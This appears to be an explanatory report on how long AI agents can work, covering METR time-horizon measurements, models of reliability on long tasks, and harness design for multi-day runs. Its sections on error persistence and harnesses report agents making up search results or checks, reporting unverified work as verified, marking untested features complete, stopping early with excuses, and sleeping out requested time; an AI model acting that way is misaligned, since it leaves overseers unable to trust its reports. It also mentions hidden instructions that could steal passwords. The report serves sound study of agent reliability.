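Even with perfect human times, a doubling may not represent the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale. METR's formula assumes that the difficulty of a task for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the human time. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape instead. In the simpler of their two models, the chance p that an AI succeeds on a task of length t follows:

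ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI's ability, β is the slope that all AIs share, and f is a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for an AI. The only restriction on f is that longer tasks can't be easier. METR's formula is the special case in which f is a straight line. A second, fuller version gives each task its own difficulty, which may lie above or below the curve, and accounts for similar tasks tending to be similarly hard.

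The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. An increase in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore reflects much less improvement than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, since their fit doesn't use release dates. The flat stretch mainly affects how to interpret the progress of older models such as GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes.

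The result is partly reassuring for week-long tasks, because the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to a straight line from half an hour up to the longest tasks in the suite. Nobody has enough data to say what happens beyond that. If tasks of 40 and 160 hours are almost equally hard for an AI, horizons would rise sharply when models reached them, even without a sudden gain in ability. Horizons would instead stall while models kept improving if long projects bring new kinds of difficulty.

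Cotra suspects that something like the former may happen, because human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, has separable parts, but they keep affecting one another, so one person working alone would probably finish soonest. A month-long project benefits from a written design and a list of separate jobs, some of which different people can do at the same time. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that consistently manage 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on software projects of any size, with some agents assigning work to others.

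She doubts that this would fully work, because someone has to divide the project, and dividing six months of work so that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. Agents do have an advantage in that they can keep far more detailed records than human teams do, because they cost little to run and don't tire of the work.

A colleague of hers has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the hours one person would need. A project that would take one engineer six months but a team two weeks would count as a two-week task. This would keep a task from seeming difficult just because it involves a lot of work. It would also make baselines even more expensive, because METR would have to hire whole teams. The task lengths would therefore almost certainly be estimates.

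### METR's November 2026 update

METR published a new task suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* as part of a wider assessment of whether public models could speed up AI research. The suite adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting. It also adds more open-ended work, including tasks that call for judgement, on which models did worse than on coding.

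*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. It takes these figures from The Information, a technology news outlet, and gives no success rate or error interval. METR's headline horizons have always been at 50% success. If the one-week figure is too, Astra's 80% horizon could be only about seven hours, assuming GPT-5's slope as in the earlier example.

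This is slightly ahead of the trend that Malo and colleagues fitted to METR's older data, which reaches a 40-hour horizon in December 2026. It is behind Cotra's guess in March that agents would have a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year on software tasks like those in METR's suite. She also thought METR might struggle to build tasks long enough to measure such a horizon.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth in a year, compared with almost sevenfold at January's 131 days. But joining the two sets of results into one trend line would be a mistake, because a time horizon depends on the population of tasks as well as the model, as Nguyen and Fithian's definition makes explicit. The increase from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to Astra's working week therefore reflects both better models and different tasks. Isolating the improvement in the models would require comparing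 Astra with older models on the same tasks.

According to Faisal, the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, so METR is less certain how long its new, longer tasks take people. If the estimates share an error of the size ErnestScribbler considered, a reported 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, or about two working days to more than two working weeks. This leaves some doubt about whether Astra has reached a week.

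This uncertainty matters more now. When models were eight doublings away from a month-long horizon, the projected date depended mainly on the doubling time. Going from a working week (40 hours) to a working month (167 hours) takes only about two doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model would reach a month-long horizon about seven and a half months after the first model to reach a week-long one. Using January's slower pace would add only a month and a half, while a 2.3-fold error in the starting point would shift the date by more than four months in either direction. More accurate measurements of how long people take on a few dozen long tasks would now improve the forecast more than a better estimate of the trend.

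Data from inside AI companies suggest that the time horizons overstate what agents do in ordinary work. In the same week as METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. The investor Ramez Naam, whose analysis Faisal describes, estimated time horizons at 80% success from internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He got about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were roughly 5 and 11 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

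Part of this gap may reflect whose working time is used to measure task length. If the companies' figures are based on employees who know the project, their horizons should be several times shorter than METR's. But even the largest difference METR found between contractors and maintainers, 18-fold, wouldn't account for a factor of 33 or 41. The rest could come from vaguer instructions, stricter standards for success, or errors in the extrapolation. At 80% success, the choice of curve alone can change a horizon by a factor of two.

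## Reliability over long tasks

Someone delegating work to an agent with a 50% time horizon of one working week needs to know how much shorter tasks must be for the agent to succeed almost every time, and whether a failed task is worth retrying.

### A half-life for agents

The simplest explanation for why agents fail more on longer tasks is that every stretch of work carries the same risk. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then falls the way a radioactive material decays:

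P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the human task length and h is the 50% horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The model is consistent with a long task being a chain of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, so it leaves little room for agents to repair their mistakes.

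The task length at which an agent succeeds with probability p is h × log₂(1/p), where h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of 40 hours, or one work week, would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours (40 × 0.322) and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes (40 × 0.0145), measured by how long the tasks take a person.

Ord judged that this curve fitted METR's 2025 data roughly as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. But it fixes the 50% horizon at 3.1 times the 80% horizon, while Kwa and colleagues measured ratios of four to six. The logistic curve can match those ratios because its slope is adjustable.

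Ord has since abandoned the constant risk. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis that used a Weibull curve, which adds a number k to the formula:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the risk per minute appears to fall as tasks get longer. Every AI model in the reanalysis had a k below 1, mostly near 0.6. The logistic curve fitted slightly better still.

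The logistic curve has a small advantage over the range that METR can measure, but that doesn't settle how agents perform at 99% success. The curve's slope is also uncertain. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's original data and got a slope for GPT-5 more than a third steeper than METR's published horizons imply. Part of the difference may come from a penalty on steep curves that METR later removed. The table applies each curve to an agent with a 40-hour horizon at 50% success.

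| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 13 hours | 35 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 6 hours | 2 minutes | 20% |
| Logistic, slope from METR's GPT-5 horizons | 7 hours | 9 minutes | 24% |
| Logistic, Zhao's slope for GPT-5 | 11.5 hours | 38 minutes | 18% |

The 80% horizons differ by a factor of about two and the 99% horizons by almost twenty. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

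METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would take hundreds more tasks. Those tasks would have to be very short, which METR says makes it harder to design them and to time people doing them. Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure even a 95% horizon.

METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, because the trends at 50% and 80% are nearly the same. The 99% horizon is about six doublings behind the 50% horizon under the half-life model, eight under the logistic curve with METR's slope, and ten under the Weibull curve. If the horizons do grow at the same rate, and January's pace of 131 days per doubling continues, agents would complete 99% of week-long tasks roughly two to four years after they first complete half of them.

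### Whether the risk changes during a task

Zhao shows that success rates at different task lengths cannot establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. This holds even when k is below 1, which seems to mean that the risk of failure falls.

Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and that the risk of failure is constant within each task. The agent succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks, so it loses 28% of its successes over the first hour of length. Going from ten-hour to eleven-hour tasks, it loses only 7% of its remaining successes, because nearly all of them are on easy tasks. The combined curve therefore makes the risk appear to fall as tasks go on. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original proposal.

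Repeated runs can distinguish the two explanations. If the risk is constant within each task, two runs of a task of length t both succeed as often as a single run of a task twice as long. The length at which both runs succeed half the time should therefore be half the ordinary horizon. If the risk rises during a task, the two lengths differ by less than a factor of two, and if it falls, they differ by more.

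Zhao found a gap small enough to rule out a constant or falling risk for all five of the strongest models in METR's original data, given some assumptions about how the tasks and runs came about. The same was true of three of the five strong models with suitable runs in METR's newer data. But when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, the gap was not small enough for any of the ten strong models.

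These results also depend on the first hour of a ten-hour task being like a one-hour task. Nobody can check this with METR's data because no task appears at two lengths. There seems to be no good evidence that the risk of failure falls and some weak evidence that it rises. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

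### One success or every success

Researchers use two measures when an agent attempts the same task k times. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. It suits work such as searching for a proof, where one correct answer is enough and a wrong one does no harm. The second, passᵏ, is the chance that every attempt succeeds, which matters more for work that an agent repeats without supervision, such as processing invoices.

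Both depend on how an agent's failures are spread across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's original horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR. Assume that "mixed" means an even chance on each attempt. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is then:

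1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − 0.5³) = 62.5%

If every task had an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The table compares the two cases.

| Attempts | At least one succeeds: thirds | At least one succeeds: independent | All succeed: thirds | All succeed: independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
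| 3 | 62.5% | 87.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 99.9% | 33.4% | 0.1% |

Retrying helps much less than you would expect from the 50% figure, because GPT-5 never solves a third of the tasks, however many times it tries. But the agent is also more consistent than you would expect.

Other models show the same pattern as GPT-5. Across 26 AI models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated runs either all passed or all failed. They would have expected about 60% if runs were independent and success depended only on the model and the task's length. Zhao cites an estimate by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that the task length at which an agent succeeds in all of four attempts on half of tasks is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary horizon. By that estimate, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed in all four attempts on half of 17-hour tasks.

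AI models are inconsistent even on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and with four chances they reached 100% on the families. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score on this stricter measure, 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

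Small error rates like these matter in long tasks, which contain many easy steps. At 98% per step, an agent that had to take 34 steps without a mistake would finish about half the time. This estimate probably exaggerates the problem for software work. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Models taking the exam also have no tools and no chance to notice and correct mistakes.

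### When checking makes an unreliable agent useful

Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends largely on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose that a task would take a person 40 hours, an agent succeeds half the time, and a perfect check takes two hours. If the agent fails, the person does the task by hand. The expected human time is 2 + 0.5 × 40, or 22 hours, a saving of almost half. Leaving aside the cost of running the agent and writing its instructions, delegation pays whenever:

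checking time < success rate × human task length

Here, a person who needs 20 hours (two and a half working days) to check the work only breaks even by delegating it.

Further attempts save a little more time if checks are quick. With GPT-5's split into thirds and up to three attempts, the person makes 1.9 checks on average and does the task by hand 37.5% of the time, for a total of about 19 hours. By the fifth attempt, another check would take more time than it saved. If each check took ten hours, the total would be 30 hours with a single attempt and 34 with up to three, so the person should do the task by hand after one failure.

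Real checks also miss some failures, and retrying increases the share of accepted results that are bad. Suppose a check accepts every good result but also one in ten bad ones. After one attempt, 9% of the accepted results are bad. If the person keeps asking for new attempts until one passes, up to three, the share rises to 16%, because tasks that the agent cannot do get three chances to be wrongly accepted. For 99% of accepted work to be good after a single attempt, the check would have to catch about 99% of the failures. A program that verifies formal proofs comes close to this, though someone still has to confirm that the proven statement is the right one. A test suite is usually weaker, particularly if the agent tries to cheat.

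Checking partway through a task can help more than checking only at the end, because it can catch errors early. Suppose the half-life model is right, an agent's half-life is 40 hours, and a 40-hour task divides into five 8-hour pieces. The agent then has an 87% chance of completing each piece. With a perfect check after every piece and up to three tries at each, it finishes the whole task 98.9% of the time, compared with 87.5% if it is checked only at the end and gets up to three tries at the whole task. Real agents would do worse, since some pieces would fail on every try and some mistakes only show up later.

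### How errors enter, persist and compound

Wang, Bai and colleagues built the HORIZON benchmark (April 2026), which lengthens tasks in controlled steps, to see where agents fail. They collected more than 3,100 runs on over 700 tasks that involved using websites, typing commands to operate a computer, querying databases or controlling a simulated robot. The models in their main comparison, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, are well behind the current best.

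Success rates held steady or declined gently at first, then dropped sharply to near zero. The drop came after very few added subtasks on websites and much later in the command-line and database tasks. If the risk of failure per subtask were constant, success would fall fastest at the start. The pattern therefore suggests that the risk grows with task length, unless the added subtasks were harder than the earlier ones. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports an accelerating risk, with performance collapsing within as few as 16 steps when agents chose the steps themselves.

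Wang, Bai and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures into seven types, after checking its labels against a person's on 40 runs. Three of the types occur mainly in long tasks: forgetting an instruction that is still in the agent's context, losing information that no longer fits there, and building on an earlier mistake. In a database task, an agent might create a table without filtering out deleted records and then use it for every later analysis. The totals would be too high even if every later step were correct. Planning errors, which can occur in tasks of any length, were also a major cause of failure.

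Long tasks tend to require more planning as well as more steps, so a failure could come from either. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) separated the two by giving models the full plan and all the facts they needed, so that they only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. Accuracy per step still fell as the run went on, and models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier errors. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. This kind of compounding error may therefore be less of a problem for current agents, most of which reason before they act.

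Wang, Wen and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how mistakes persist. They examined 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. Copies of Claude read each run in full and recorded where the first damaging error occurred, what happened to it and whether it was noticed. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run and had no visible effect until a further 67% of the run had passed. In 42% of the runs, the agent had enough information but made a wrong decision, and in 26% it made something up, such as a search result or a check it had never carried out.

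In 68 of the 95 runs, the agent could have caught the error because something contradicted its mistaken belief before the run failed. Agents acted on the contradiction in only seven of those runs. They never mentioned it in 41, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify the locations of some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

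Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses completely removed the error, though four removed part of it. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the assumption that had caused the trouble, so the same problem returned in another form.

Agents do sometimes recover from their mistakes. The study includes only failed runs, so it leaves out every run in which an agent corrected its mistake and succeeded. Even some of the failed runs contain successful repairs. In 11 of the 88 runs that people had labelled earlier, Claude placed the damaging error later than the human label, usually because the agents had fixed the labelled mistake and a different one had caused the failure. The evidence also depends on Claude's labels, which nobody has systematically checked by hand. They fell within one step of the human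 labels 59% of the time, though the two kinds of label answer slightly different questions.

Models have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues compared 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 by a later model and found that the later model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action. Kwa and colleagues don't give a recovery rate for week-long work, where an agent may need to find an error days after making it.

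Restoring an earlier saved state would fix only some of these failures. Wang, Wen and colleagues estimate that returning the agent to the moment before its error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would probably have made the same mistake again.

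## How harnesses keep an agent working for days

Developers build more than saved states into a harness so that an agent can work for days. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes such a run from start to finish. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 4.6 write a Boltzmann solver, a program that predicts statistical patterns in the afterglow of the Big Bang. The solver had to match an established one called CLASS and also be differentiable, meaning that it can calculate how its output responds to small changes in the input, which makes fitting cosmological models to data much faster. Specialist groups have built differentiable solvers with some of CLASS's features, typically over months or years of researcher time. Claude worked on its version for a few days while Mishra-Sharma, who mainly works in another field, checked in occasionally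 by phone.

### Turning the request into a plan

Mishra-Sharma first worked out a plan with Claude. The plan was to reproduce all of CLASS's features and match its main scientific outputs to within 0.1%, about how closely CLASS agrees with the other standard solver. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, keeps the plan file in the model's context throughout, and Claude could edit it as it learned more.

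Without a plan, agents tend to attempt everything at once. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, by ericfode, summarises Anthropic's earlier experiments, in which agents ran out of context partway through and left broken code with no notes. Agents may also attempt too little. An engineer at Anthropic who built a harness for making web applications found that, without a planning step, the agent started coding immediately and produced an app with fewer features. When the harness included planning, a separate agent expanded a one-sentence request for a video-game maker into 16 features, which a second agent built in ten stages.

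An error in a plan can spread to everything that follows from it, so the engineer told the planning agent to leave out detailed technical decisions. An agent can also follow its plan too closely. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it instead of trying another approach.

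### Tools and a limited context

Tools let an agent run its code and see what happens instead of guessing, but they also let it do damage. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that Claude once accidentally killed the loop that kept it running. In several of METR's runs on a task that allowed only a few queries, Opus 4.5 used most of the queries in an automated script that never printed the results.

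Tools also create a security problem. Anthropic's hosted agent service originally kept passwords in the same environment as the code the agent wrote, so an attacker who hid instructions in something the agent read might have obtained the passwords. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains how Anthropic moved them out of the agent's reach.

Every result takes up space in the context window, the text a model can consider at once. Models tend to lose track of what they are doing as the window fills. Carlini therefore designed the compiler project's tests to print a few lines at most and write everything else to a log file, where Claude could search for it.

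When the context window is nearly full, most harnesses summarise the older material and let the agent continue from the summary, a process developers call compaction. OpenAI built this into GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which worked on some internal test tasks for more than 24 hours. But it is hard to predict which details the agent will need. For example, a progress file like the solver's might record that a standard method for solving equations had failed and that Claude had switched to another. If a summary left that out, Claude could easily spend hours trying the first method again.

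Mishra-Sharma addressed this by having Claude keep a progress file of what it had finished, how accurate the solver was, and which approaches had failed and why. Summarising the context doesn't alter this file, but the file contains only what the agent chose to record. Anthropic's hosted service stores a complete log of the run outside the context window, where the agent can reread any part of it. However, the agent still has to recognise that it is missing something before it will look there.

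Some harnesses reset the context completely and give a fresh agent a written handover. Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrapped up its work early when it seemed to be approaching its context limit. Summarising the context didn't fix this, because the same agent carried on and still acted as if it were short of space. Resets did, but they used more tokens, took longer and depended on a complete handover. Anthropic called the resets "dead weight" when it tried the same harness with Opus 4.5, which didn't wrap up early.

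### Tests and other checks

An agent that works alone for days needs a way to tell whether it is making progress. Claude wrote tests that compared the new solver's results with CLASS's and ran them continually. For a while, though, it tested only one set of cosmological parameters, so the solver could have been wrong for every other set and still passed. It also spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted at once.

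Carlini concluded that a test suite for autonomous work has to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agent will solve the wrong problem. Late in the compiler project, the features Claude added often broke existing ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks on every change. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. A run with no interventions can therefore still depend on a lot of skilled human work, much of it on the harness.

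Tests are harder to write when there is no reference program to copy. The engineer with the web-application harness found that agents confidently praised their own work, even when it was plainly mediocre, and so had another agent check it. The evaluator clicked through the running app as a user would and sent back a list of faults. In one run, an agent built a music-production program that looked impressive, but the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button switched on without recording anything.

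The evaluator was a poor tester at first. It would find a real fault, decide that the fault didn't matter, and approve the work. The engineer spent several rounds comparing its verdicts with their own and rewriting its instructions. Even then, the evaluator missed bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly.

### Saving work and starting again

Mishra-Sharma told Claude to save its work to git, a version-control system, after every meaningful piece of progress, and never to save code that broke a passing test. If the agent went wrong, someone could go back to an earlier version, and if its time on the computing cluster ran out, it would lose little work. The next session could read the progress file and start on the next task.

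Anthropic's hosted service applies the same idea to the harness itself. The company originally ran everything in one container, an isolated software environment, and lost the session if the container failed. Now a replacement harness can read the stored log and resume from the last recorded event. This protects the run against crashes, but a saved state or log preserves unnoticed mistakes, which can compound.

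A new session can also misread the work it inherits. In Anthropic's early experiments, later sessions saw how much had been built and wrongly declared the whole project finished. Anthropic responded with a list of features, each with a flag for whether it passed its tests, according to a conference write-up by AI Engineer (2026). The team stored the list in JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it. The flags can still be wrong, because agents often marked a feature as complete without testing it from end to end, according to ericfode's summary.

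### Dividing the work between agents

Using several agents can save time and keep the details of each job out of the main agent's context. But the solver was poorly suited to a large team of agents, because a small error in one stage of the calculation can subtly alter every later stage. Mishra-Sharma thought a single agent that called on helpers when necessary would be better at tracing such errors.

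The work on Carlini's compiler was easier to divide. Each of 16 agents claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, git forced the second to choose another. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. When the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

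Carlini got the agents making progress again by compiling most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the cause was probably in the selected files, so different agents could look for different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took further searching. Redesigning the harness when the agents were stuck was surely an intervention, and perhaps a decisive one, even though Carlini didn't write the compiler's code.

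Agents can also supervise one another. OpenAI (2026) describes a demonstration in which its coding agent, Codex, spent about 12 hours rewriting a software-building tool in another programming language. Codex handed parts of the job to sub-agents and set up a "watchdog" agent to keep the work in line with the requirements. But a watchdog is also a model, and may be as lenient as Anthropic's evaluator was before it got better instructions.

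### Deciding when to stop

Agents sometimes find an excuse to stop before finishing a long task. Mishra-Sharma gives the example of an agent suggesting that it was getting late and they should resume tomorrow. A common remedy is the Ralph loop, which sends the agent back to work whenever it claims to have finished. A typical command tells Claude to continue until the solver is accurate to 0.1% across the entire parameter range. The loop runs for up to 20 rounds and ends early only if Claude replies "DONE".

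The loop makes it harder for the agent to stop early by default, but it ends when the agent reports that the task is complete, even if that report is false. Claude's solver matched CLASS to within 1% across its various outputs but wasn't accurate enough in every regime, and Mishra-Sharma doesn't consider it production-grade. The remaining faults could take a long time to fix, which also weakens the comparison with the specialists' months or years of work.

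OpenAI's Codex has a "goal" mode with a stricter rule. According to *Codex CLI /goal* (Vaughan, 2026), the harness repeatedly prompts the agent to check each requirement against concrete evidence, such as a file or a test result, before marking the goal as complete. When the token budget is nearly gone, the harness prompts the agent to summarise what it has done and what remains instead of starting anything new. OpenAI uses the text of the goal as both the starting instruction and the test of completion, so its wording matters a great deal. If a user asks for a "better" website, the agent has to decide for itself when the site is better.

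Carlini's loop had no stopping rule and started a new session as soon as the last one ended. This keeps an agent from stopping early but doesn't limit how much time it can waste. Left alone, Claude would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them.

### How much the harness adds

Researchers and developers disagree about how much these parts add to what a model can do. Chen and colleagues argue that the harness is often what limits the length of the tasks an agent can complete, although they say that measuring how much the model and the harness each contribute is an open problem. Michael Bolin, who leads the open-source version of Codex, told Turing Post that the model will dominate the experience but that there is a lot of room for innovation in the harness.

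The LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* attributes much of the improvement in AI coding between April and December 2025 to Claude Code and Codex. METR had tested models in these harnesses several times, although the post originally criticised it for not doing so. In February 2026, METR published a comparison on its enlarged task suite.

METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, its own simple loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a more elaborate METR harness. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the best one. Claude Code produced a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of METR's bootstrap resamples, which is almost exactly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

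The LessWrong author said in the comments that they had missed METR's tests and found the result really surprising. One explanation is that Claude Code and Codex are mostly for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, even though there was no user to respond. METR also thinks the commercial harnesses might have done moderately better with some extra prompting against giving up early.

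The result may not hold for work lasting days. METR's tasks rarely take a person more than a day or two, and agents usually work faster, so there was less need for handovers, progress files and restarts than in the solver project. ReAct and Triframe are also adequate harnesses, so the comparison doesn't measure how a model would do without tools or without a way to continue past its context limit.

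A harness built for one kind of work might help more. Anthropic's agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the proof language Lean using a new harness based on Prove2Me, a platform that tracks which theorems depend on which. But nobody seems to have published a run of the same model on the same proof with the same budget and a simpler harness.

### Harness or token budget

A more elaborate harness often uses far more tokens, which makes it hard to tell whether the design or the extra tokens produced the improvement. Anthropic's engineer gave Opus 4.5 the request for a video-game maker twice, once as a single agent and once with the planner, builder and evaluator. The single agent's games didn't respond to the controls. The full harness produced a working game maker with some flaws, but its run cost over 20 times as much.

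For the same money, the engineer could have run the single agent about 20 times. If each attempt had a 10% chance of producing a working game maker, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

This probably overstates how well the single agent would do, since repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way and someone would have to find the working version. But it shows why comparing one run of each, at very different prices, can't isolate what the harness adds.

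METR handled this better by giving each model the same token budget in both harnesses, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. It then checked whether the agents were still improving as they approached the limit. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off, so METR ran it again with 32 million tokens, and its time horizon barely changed. On tasks of this length, the choice of harness made little difference either.

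*Codex 301 Advanced Features and Automations*, a set of training slides, describes a 25-hour run by OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex that used 13 million tokens, well within METR's range. Longer projects can use far more. Carlini's compiler used about 2.14 billion, almost 70 times METR's largest budget if both count tokens in the same way. We can't tell from METR's test whether a single agent in a simple loop could have built the compiler with that many tokens.

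Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 2.8% higher on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, when it could start subagents than in the best single-agent runs. Each subagent has its own context window, so part of this small gain could come from reading more text in total.

Anthropic's engineer first cut the harness back radically, which lowered the quality, but couldn't tell which missing part was responsible. Removing parts one at a time taught the engineer more. With the newer Opus 4.6, the engineer could drop the division into stages, and the builder still worked coherently for over two hours on the music program. That run took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator had become unnecessary for easier apps but still caught missing features in harder ones. These are one person's judgements of a few runs, but they suggest that a harness helps most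 with work just beyond what the model can do reliably alone, and that a better model makes some of the harness redundant.

Carlini tried to build the same compiler with each model in the Claude 4 series, which allows a rough comparison of the models. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any real large project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. Carlini was also improving the tests, so better models may not account for all of the progress.

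### Asking an agent to work for a set time

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the clearest 2026 experiment that varies the model and the harness independently. It measures whether agents work for as long as they are told to, rather than whether they succeed. It tested agents on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including science questions, programming and automated research. Each agent did each task in three separate runs, with a different requested working time in each. The longest request was typically 16 times the shortest, and requests ranged from one minute to 60 hours. The instruction told the agent to work for the full period, but nothing forced it to.

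GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, compared with 39% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4% for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable's run time depended mostly on its own estimate of how long the task needed. It typically ran for 1.8 times the requested time when the request was shortest and 0.3 times when it was longest. On open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve, its run time varied much more with the request, though it still tended to stop early. When asked to spend 10, 40 and 150 minutes on one optimisation problem, it spent 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes.

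The two OpenAI models ran in Codex and Fable ran in Claude Code, so the harness might have explained the gap. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko therefore swapped the harnesses on 34 of the tasks, asking the agents to work for up to 80 minutes. They summarised each agent's response with a slope s, where running time is proportional to the requested time to the power s. The slope is 1 if an agent follows requests perfectly and 0 if it ignores them. The last column of the table uses the slope to calculate how many times longer each agent works when the request is 16 times longer (16ˢ).

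| Agent | On time | Typical miss | Slope | Increase for a 16-fold request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 5% | 3.14× | 0.07 | 1.2× |
| Fable 5.1 in Codex | 1% | 2.99× | 0.23 | 1.9× |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 61% | 1.10× | 0.92 | 12.8× |
| GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code | 27% | 1.34× | 0.78 | 8.7× |

Switching models changed the slope by about 0.7 in either harness, while switching harnesses changed it by about 0.15. Fable remained far behind Astra in both harnesses. But the harness did affect precision, since Astra's share of on-time runs fell by more than half in Claude Code. The swapped runs went through a different service provider, although a check on some of Fable's runs suggested this had little effect.

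An agent that runs for the requested time hasn't necessarily worked for all of it. The researchers read the records of 49 on-time Astra runs on practical tasks. In 11, the agent was still changing its result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24, it was rechecking earlier work, which can be useful. In the other 14, it appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. Fable was still doing productive work near the end of all four of its on-time runs on such tasks.

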